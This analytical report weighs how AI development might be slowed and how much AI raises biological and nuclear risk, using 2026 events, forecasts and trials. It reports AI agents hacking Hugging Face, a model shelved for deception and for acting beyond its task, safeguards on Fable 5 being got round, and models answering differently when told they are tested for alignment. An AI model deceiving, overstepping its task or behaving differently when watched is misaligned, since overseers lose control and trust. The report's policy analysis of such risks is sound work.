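Training looks most like the nuclear case. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest features. Governments that control these suppliers could find out who can train a frontier model and limit how many can. But enriched uranium has only a few uses, while hospitals, banks and film studios use the same chips that train AI, so limiting the chips would disrupt many more people.

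After training, AI becomes more like encryption because a model is a file. A company that publishes its model can't take it back, and anyone with enough hardware can run it. The amount of hardware needed is also falling. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years. A slowdown therefore has to take effect before developers release a model, and preferably before they train it. Any limit on hardware would also have to become stricter over time.

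Low demand makes a technology easier to slow, and this is the condition AI is furthest from meeting. Companies expect large profits from AI and armed forces want it, so each has a reason to continue when a rival stops.

Recombinant DNA scores poorly on all three conditions, yet its pause was the most complete. The researchers who wanted to do the experiments asked for the pause themselves, limited it to two kinds of work, and planned a meeting to decide what should come next. Sandberg's list doesn't include this kind of self-restraint. The precedent gives some reason for hope about AI, since the heads of several leading companies called for slower development in September 2026. But Berg's colleagues had no product to sell and no investors, and waiting a few months did them little harm as long as their competitors waited too.

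### Has anything slowed AI in 2026?

Delaying the whole field of AI postpones when anyone can build the next, more capable system, which gives people much more time to prevent a catastrophe from future AI. Delaying a single product may prevent harm from that model, but it adds little of this time because it only postpones when customers can use it.

A pause by the leading AI company alone may barely delay the field, because the delay depends mostly on how far behind its nearest rival is. Suppose three companies would reach some dangerous capability in 24, 26 and 30 months. If the first pauses for six months, the second still reaches it in 26 months, only two months later than the first would have. If all three pause for six months, the delay is six months.

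On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access by all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two models share an underlying system, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was open only to selected partners for cyberdefence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

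The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company says several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if it is right, the order removed very little risk.

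Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The government didn't apply it that widely. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and its competitors carried on. The ban on foreign employees could have slowed Anthropic's research, but probably not by much in 18 days.

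OpenAI's restrictions were voluntary. TechSpot reports that in August, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other organisations, the company said it was slowing development and delaying its new Astra model, which had "critical" cybersecurity capabilities. It also paused its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that the company gave no date for resuming. Of all the year's events, this pause comes closest to delaying the field, because it stopped the training of a more capable system, although it bound only one company.

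On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. OpenAI did give up a finished product, but its customers had other new models to use. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*), so customers waited perhaps a month or so longer than planned for an improved Astra.

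OpenAI has also promised to argue for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Such standards could delay the whole field if governments and rival companies adopted them.

Limits on computing power apply at an earlier stage, when models are trained. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, Chinese developers could use chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

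That would delay Moonshot substantially, but it wouldn't directly change when the most capable systems arrive, because Chinese companies are some months behind the American leaders. It could still help a later slowdown. American companies with a longer lead can pause for longer before anyone overtakes them, though they may prefer to use the lead to go faster.

American voters have turned against data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) describes local votes on 3 November, of which CNBC counted 41 in ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A few dozen local defeats may raise costs and postpone some construction, but a developer who loses one site can look for another. The defeats would delay AI development only if they spread so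 widely that companies ran short of places to build.

Forecasters expect governments to do more. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance that a major government would restrict an AI system's first public release by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The survey closed two days before the June directive, which doesn't count as such a restriction because the models were already public. Experts who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold a Mythos model and to new European powers that took effect in August. Those who expected a late one thought voluntary restraint would replace government action.

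A funder who used these figures as the chance of a slowdown would overestimate it, because a government blocking one release for a month would count, even if every company carried on training. The chance of a restriction that delays the whole field by a year must be lower, and may be much lower.

### If every technology arrives in the end

Some people think slowing is pointless because somebody will eventually build whatever is possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a careful version of this prediction, which he calls the technology completion conjecture. He proposes that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will in time obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg's example is the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s, most of which engineers had built by 1991.

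The conjecture is hard to test, since its defenders can always say that an unbuilt machine will come later. It also doesn't specify when a technology will arrive. Babbage's machine arrived more than 160 years late, although the workshops of his time could probably have built it. A delay that long for AI would matter a great deal to everyone alive today.

Suppose a technology is certain to arrive, and once it does, it brings a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year. If it arrives in 2030, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is about 6.8%. If a ban delays it until 2050, the chance is about 4.9%. So even a ban that eventually fails would reduce the risk this century by nearly two percentage points.

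If the danger comes all at once, when the technology is introduced, delay alone only postpones it. Having protection ready first would help, which is the idea behind differential technology development. Sandberg imagines a world in which people invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, and so avoided the epidemics that devastated the Americas. People in that world still invent both, as the conjecture requires, but in a safer order.

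Biologists did something similar on a small scale in the 1970s. At Asilomar they proposed using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and by the end of 1976 a team in Alabama had developed a strain that NIH approved for riskier experiments.

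## How much does AI raise biological risk?

The comparison so far has mostly treated AI and dangerous pathogens as separate problems. But if AI systems help people make pathogens, slowing AI would also prevent some pandemics. How many it would prevent depends on uplift, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to do a dangerous task.

AI could enable more people to attempt an attack, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or give attackers more harmful pathogens. These effects multiply. In an invented example, 100,000 people could make a dangerous virus, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of trying in a given year, so there is an average of one attempt a century. If a tenth of attempts start an epidemic and the average epidemic kills 2 million people, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.1% and the expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year. If AI then doubles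 the number of capable people, the success rate and the deaths per epidemic, the yearly chance rises fourfold to 0.4% and the expected toll rises eightfold to 16,000. A forecast of the chance alone would miss the doubling in deaths per epidemic.

### A model of attacks by individuals

Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, applies this reasoning to individuals and very small groups who might engineer a virus. Its model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past the authorities and other defences, the chance that a capable person tries in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

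Righetti compares a baseline with a future in which AI enables another 10% of science and technology graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helps people plan attacks.

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and technology graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
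| Share able to make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Attempts per year per million capable people, baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attempts per year per million capable people, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. In both cases, an attack has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, which would then kill about 2.5 million people. (The totals come from simulations that vary every quantity, so multiplying the central figures gives only roughly the same totals.) Righetti values the additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, the level that OpenAI's safety framework treats as severe harm. If AI also helped attackers find pathogens capable of causing an epidemic, expected deaths would reach 50,000 a year.

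In the table, PhDs make up about half of the capable people who try in the baseline but only a tenth with AI, excluding those who would be stopped. Most of the new risk comes from graduates without specialist training, which is why so much research on uplift has tested novices.

The absolute figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15% to about 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave median estimates of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. AI raises the chance six- or sevenfold in both sets of estimates, but the reviewers were working from the same model, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. The rate of attempts must be the hardest input to check, because bioterrorist attacks have been very rare.

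These epidemics are also much smaller than the catastrophes in the 2022 tournament. Righetti's upper figure is 10 million deaths, about an eightieth of the tournament's threshold. The model leaves out governments and large organisations, which might be able to do far more damage.

### What experts predicted in 2025

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about a wider class of events: human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Superforecasters gave similar answers. If the annual chance stayed at 0.3% for ten years, the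 chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3%. At 1.5% a year, it would be about 14%.

In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030. According to the institute, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. AI has probably also reached another of the survey's thresholds by giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats. There is no comparable evidence for the survey scenarios in which AI enables 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

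The experts' answers are probably best read as meaning that the risk would be "several times higher", not as calculated rates, so the risk may not now be 1.5% a year. Later in 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists, the institute asked 77 forecasters about a slightly broader event in the same year, and their median was still 0.3%. The real test score seems to have changed forecasts much less than the hypothetical one. The experts also put the risk at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza, which is lower than their figure for a high test score, even though non-experts being able to make influenza sounds far more dangerous.

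The experts estimated that two policies together would lower the risk in the 1.25% scenario to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase without slowing AI. The first would require frontier models to be proprietary and protected against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Under the second, major economies would require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and the sequences they request.

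That estimate depends on safeguards that cover every capable model and keep working. Developers still publish capable models that anyone can run, so the condition about proprietary models doesn't hold. Filters can also lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's blocking filters did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, up to April 2026.

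### A trial with 153 novices

The risk depends on what people can do with AI's answers, which tests of the AI alone don't measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this directly for the non-profit Active Site in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025.

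The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

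Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people succeeded. The result is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but not against a modest one.

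Other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and the group finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. But Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

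The trial also bears on Righetti's scenario, in which AI enables another 10% of graduates to synthesise influenza. For the core tasks, the top of the 95% range is 2.62 times the control group's rate, or about 17%. That is just over ten percentage points above the control group, so the result almost rules out an effect of that size in mid-2025. Making influenza would be harder than the core tasks, because participants were given all their materials and did the steps as separate exercises.

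### What forecasters made of the trial

Before anyone knew the results, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard their techniques are for beginners, though with only 17 of them, their larger error could be chance.

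Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, nine raised it and thirty did not change it.

Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026, in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and 5% of the internet group. This fivefold uplift slightly more than doubled the median risk estimate, from 0.3% to 0.7%. A rise of less than fivefold makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk. For example, if people like those in the trial contributed 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3%, their contribution would grow to 0.5 points. The other 0.2 points, from trained people, governments and laboratory accidents, would stay the same, making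 the total 0.7%. A success rate of 50% raised the estimate to 1.3%.

Forecasters don't expect such results soon. They predicted that if the trial were repeated with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These predictions may be too low. The forecasters had overestimated AI's help in the first trial and may have overcorrected, and forecasters in the 2025 survey badly underestimated progress on the virology test.

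### Why AI does better on tests than novices do with AI

AI helps novices a great deal on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. However, the commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that the underlying accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI still got about five in six answers wrong.

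AI models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that some of the gap between test scores and laboratory results comes from the users. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

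Poor advice from the models also contributed to the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. It finds that only 29 participants had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 participants as having requested the right materials, which put the success rate at 21% and made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. The people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so better advice might not have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%.

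Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Better models could therefore raise success rates even if they taught no manual skills, so the null result from 2025 may not hold for long.

Researchers still disagree about how much protection the manual skills provide. Biologists call these skills tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up through practice or from a colleague. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, citing a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The bomb-maker is a single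 case from chemistry, and nobody counts the people who tried something similar and gave up. But the trial gives the papers' argument some support, since about one novice in fifteen completed the core tasks in eight weeks without any AI.

### The models of 2026

No published trial of this kind seems to have tested the 2026 models yet. The AI company Reflection has begun laboratory trials, but its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which novices only had to write a plan, using either Reflection's Beam model or the rival Kimi K3. The sample was small, and the result was not statistically significant.

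AI models' scores on biology tests have kept rising. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that virologists answering within their own specialties scored 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the best model when the test came out scored 43.8%. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a score of 58% for Mythos 5.1. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many test questions no longer distinguish between models, but that the recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think matter for real risks.

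Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. The company calls this a cautious assumption, because it can't say with confidence whether the model can give that much help. It judges that the model can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Biology experts who tried to misuse a version without safeguards gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time. They found errors of a factor of ten or more, doses that turned out to be guesses, and overconfident plans that the model revised only when a user challenged them, which novices would be the least likely to do.

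These are a company's judgements about its own product, and a commercial developer has reasons to avoid alarming conclusions. But Anthropic applies its strictest biological safeguards anyway, and loses some legitimate customers as a result. The best guess is probably that 2026 models help novices noticeably more than the 2025 models did, but by less than the fivefold uplift that the forecasters considered. Another laboratory trial could quickly overturn that guess. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, so the foundation with $100 million could pay for several.

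### Trained people and biological design tools

One of the novice trial's researchers, writing for METR, points out that the trial directly tested only one route to an attack. The researcher thinks the result is still informative about other routes, partly because AI models' scores in different fields tend to rise together. But the trial didn't measure how much AI helps a team of experts design something new. A trial of that would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define without a standard procedure, and the work itself could be dangerous.

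Trained people may gain more from today's models because they can spot bad advice. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In a later exercise with Mythos 5.1, five PhD biologists each worked with an AI specialist on a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the teams led by plant disease specialists from those led by general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise shows that AI can narrow the gap between generalists and specialists, but it had no comparison group without AI, so it couldn't measure how much the model improved their work.

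Actual misuse also seems to involve trained people. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which Anthropic stopped people from using its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that researchers linked to hostile states routinely get round its access controls, not as a sign that an attack was near. It can be hard to tell whether such researchers mean harm, and a laboratory accident could start an outbreak even if they don't.

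The trial also gave participants only general-purpose chatbots, not biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences. These tools could affect how harmful a pathogen is as well as who can make one. Bettelheim and Owens report that a Stanford team used one in 2026 to design a synthetic virus unlike any found in nature. They also cite researchers who warn that developers often release such models without basic safety checks. If these tools made pathogens more harmful, the same number of attacks could do more damage, and surveys that count epidemics above 100,000 deaths would not capture much of the difference.

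Automation could weaken the barrier that stopped most of the novices. Scientific American reports that an AI system ran more than 36,000 tests in an automated laboratory over two months and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40%. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, expects laboratories that take orders remotely to remove the need for years of hands-on training. Someone who could send experiments to such a laboratory would need few of the manual skills that the novices lacked in 2025. The laboratory's operators would therefore have to check their customers as carefully as companies that sell DNA do.

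## How much does AI raise nuclear risk?

The case that AI makes nuclear war more likely rests mainly on arguments about how leaders and armed forces would behave, because nobody can run a trial of a nuclear crisis the way researchers can watch novices use AI in a laboratory. Five mechanisms come up most often: faulty warnings and advice, less time to decide, better tracking of hidden weapons, cyberattacks on command systems, and a race to superintelligence in which the losing side is tempted to attack.

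### Warnings and advice

Nuclear-armed states watch for incoming missiles with satellites and radar. American systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, as Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. More capable AI could combine many kinds of data into one assessment for a leader and suggest responses. If that assessment is wrong, the leader might retaliate against an attack that never happened, even if humans keep control of the launch decision.

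Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns that merging data in this way "may create false confidence" in what leaders think they know (Arms Control Association, *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, 2026). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that adversaries can trick frontier models, and that officials who forget this may rely too much on the models in a crisis (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

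AI could also prevent false alarms, depending on how armed forces connect it to the warning system. Suppose the present system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and AI would recognise nine in ten of them as false. If AI can only veto alarms, false alarms fall to one a century. If it can only add alarms, and adds one false alarm every ten years, the rate doubles to one every five years. A veto would sometimes block a real warning, so armed forces may not want it.

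It isn't clear how much nuclear forces will use AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think the Pentagon is less interested in AI for nuclear operations than for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But in a crisis leaders also depend on ordinary military intelligence, and the Pentagon has already used AI for that in Iran. A rule that covered only nuclear systems would not cover that use.

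### Less time to decide

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race in military AI would speed up warfare and leave leaders less time in a crisis. A government that feared losing its chance to respond might then automate the launch decision. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the country's leaders, is a precedent. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

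However, the defender's use of AI doesn't change how long a missile takes to arrive. If the flight takes 30 minutes and officers need 12 minutes to confirm the warning, AI that halved the confirmation time would give the leader 24 minutes to decide instead of 18. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists this extra time among the stabilising effects of AI. The time pressure would have to come from something else, such as a conventional war that moves too fast for people to follow.

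AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide whether to launch, but that fighting at machine speed could still make people more likely to start a nuclear war. This risk seems more plausible than a machine deciding to launch, since leaders have little to gain from giving up control of their most powerful weapons.

### Finding hidden weapons

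States put some of their nuclear weapons on submarines and mobile launchers so that no enemy can destroy them all. As long as enough would survive for the state to retaliate, striking first would be disastrous for the attacker. AI that could find submarines and launchers in huge amounts of sensor data would weaken this protection. States might respond by building more weapons or, in a crisis, by firing before they lost the ones they had.

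An attacker would need near-perfect tracking of submarines to prevent retaliation. Suppose a country has five submarines at sea and its enemy has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. If those chances are independent, the enemy sinks all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), which leaves a 41% chance of retaliation from a vessel that may carry dozens of warheads. At 99% for each submarine, the chance of retaliation is still about 5%. The chances may not be independent, though, because a breakthrough in sensing could expose every submarine at once.

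The political scientist James Fearon argues that defenders have countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

The 2024 nuclear survey is some evidence against this theory. Williams and colleagues asked participants how their forecasts would change if ballistic missile submarines became more detectable, and the median forecast of a nuclear catastrophe didn't change. Some participants may have pictured only a small improvement in detection, or assumed that land-based missiles would still deter an attack. A minority may also have been more worried, which the median wouldn't show. Still, anyone who considers submarine tracking a leading cause of nuclear war has to explain why most of these participants weren't more alarmed by it.

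### Cyberattacks on command systems

An attacker who got into a nuclear command network could blind its sensors, insert false data or cut the links that carry orders. A government that expected to lose those links might let local commanders launch on their own authority. Rendall and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, in which a government doesn't know its systems are compromised and enters a confrontation overconfident.

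AI systems have some of the skills needed to hack military networks, as OpenAI's agents showed when they hacked Hugging Face. But a commercial platform is a much easier target than a military network, and defenders can use AI too. According to Scharre and Depp, work to bring AI into the cybersecurity of American nuclear command has continued. Governments keep their attacks and defences secret, so outsiders can't tell whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

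### A race to superintelligence

If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all others, a rival that was falling behind might prefer to fight while it still could. Historians and political scientists have long seen shifts in power as a cause of war. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes such shifts harder to judge because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. Both sides might therefore expect to win.

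Some American officials already treat AI as a race of this kind. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the best people at most mental tasks. But Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

Attacking a nuclear-armed rival would make sense only under extreme assumptions. Suppose a government thinks a nuclear war would be half as bad as permanent domination, and that an attack would certainly stop the rival's project. It would gain by attacking only if it thought the chance of domination without an attack was above 50%. If the attack had only a 50% chance of stopping the project, the government would gain nothing by attacking, even if domination were otherwise certain. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four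 years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. Sabotage or espionage would be safer for a government that was falling behind, although either could lead to an unplanned war.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested language models in simulated nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes games between two invented nuclear powers, each led by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total. On every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

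In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for battlefield use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because a rule meant to imitate accidents sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

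*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) got very different results from multiple-choice questions. It gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, each with a real nuclear-armed state as the decision-maker, and asked every question five times. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

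Part of the gap arises because Payne's rate is per game, while the multiple-choice test's rate is per answer. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of nuclear use in the multiple-choice test, at 1.9%. If each decision in a game independently had a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's players could win or lose, and in some scenarios they were told that the opportunity might not come again.

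The models' answers are also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 10% of answers when advising the United States and 31% when advising North Korea. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 models rated their willingness to start a war, not specifically a nuclear one, from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3.

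If one sentence can do that, these games are weak evidence about what a model would recommend inside a military system with its own instructions and data. They are even weaker evidence about what governments would do, because no government has proposed letting a language model decide on nuclear use, and officials can ignore bad advice. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China game, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

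A better experiment would put officials through the same simulated crisis with and without AI advice and compare their decisions. This would be the nuclear counterpart of the laboratory trial with novices and would probably cost a small fraction of the foundation's $100 million. But the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that no current simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis.

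### What forecasters expect

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, and the forecasting site Metaculus asked forecasters with excellent track records about AI in nuclear command. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022), the median forecaster gave a 20% chance that the United States would make a neural network an essential part of its nuclear command systems by 2028 and that the public would know about it by 2038. The figure for China was 15%.

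These figures partly reflect secrecy. One forecaster put the chance of taking this step at 70% for China and 60% for the United States, but put the chance that the public would learn of it at 15% for China and 35% for the United States. Multiplied together, these estimates give the chance that a country takes the step and the public learns of it, which is about 11% for China and 21% for the United States. None of the project's questions covered whether AI would cause a nuclear war.

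The 2024 nuclear survey comes closer to answering that question. The median expert expected limits on AI in nuclear command to reduce the risk of a catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster expected a 7% reduction. If such limits work only by removing dangers that AI creates, AI in nuclear command accounts for at least those shares of the risk. That is about one percentage point of the experts' 5% risk by 2045, and 0.07 points of the superforecasters' 1%. Both figures come from multiplying medians, and they leave out submarine tracking and the race to superintelligence.

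### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements. President Biden and President Xi jointly affirmed this principle in November 2024, and the Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026. But as of July 2026, the states had not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major powers were not discussing how to enforce the principle. They could start in the dialogue on nuclear risks that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to in November.

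The American commitment is broader than the joint statement with China. It covers "informing and executing" the president's decisions, so it applies to warning and advice as well as launch. The joint statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a leader who ordered a launch because of false information from AI would not have broken it.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* advises against any use of AI in automated retaliation. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, the same organisation calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out failsafe reviews that cover AI. AI could also help inspectors monitor arms control agreements, according to Rendall and colleagues, which might make new limits easier to accept.

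Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than other agreements on either AI or nuclear weapons. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for rules made now to stay useful for years. Perry World House is starting a project to find such agreements, so it has a reason to be hopeful, but the joint statement with China is a real example of one.

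### Rules for armed forces or slower AI?

A funder can reduce some of these dangers without slowing AI in general. The table gives a rough judgement for each danger, based on how it would lead to war.

| Danger | Military rule that could reduce it | Would slower frontier AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty warnings and advice | Independent checks on what AI tells leaders | Somewhat, by allowing more time for testing |
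| Less time to decide | No automated launch; fewer missiles on high alert | A little |
| Tracking of hidden weapons | Limits on tracking, though very hard to verify | Perhaps, but specialised AI may be enough |
| Cyberattacks on command systems | A pledge not to attack them, also hard to verify | Yes, if it held back hacking skills |
| Race to superintelligence | None that covers only military use | Yes, if rivals slowed too |

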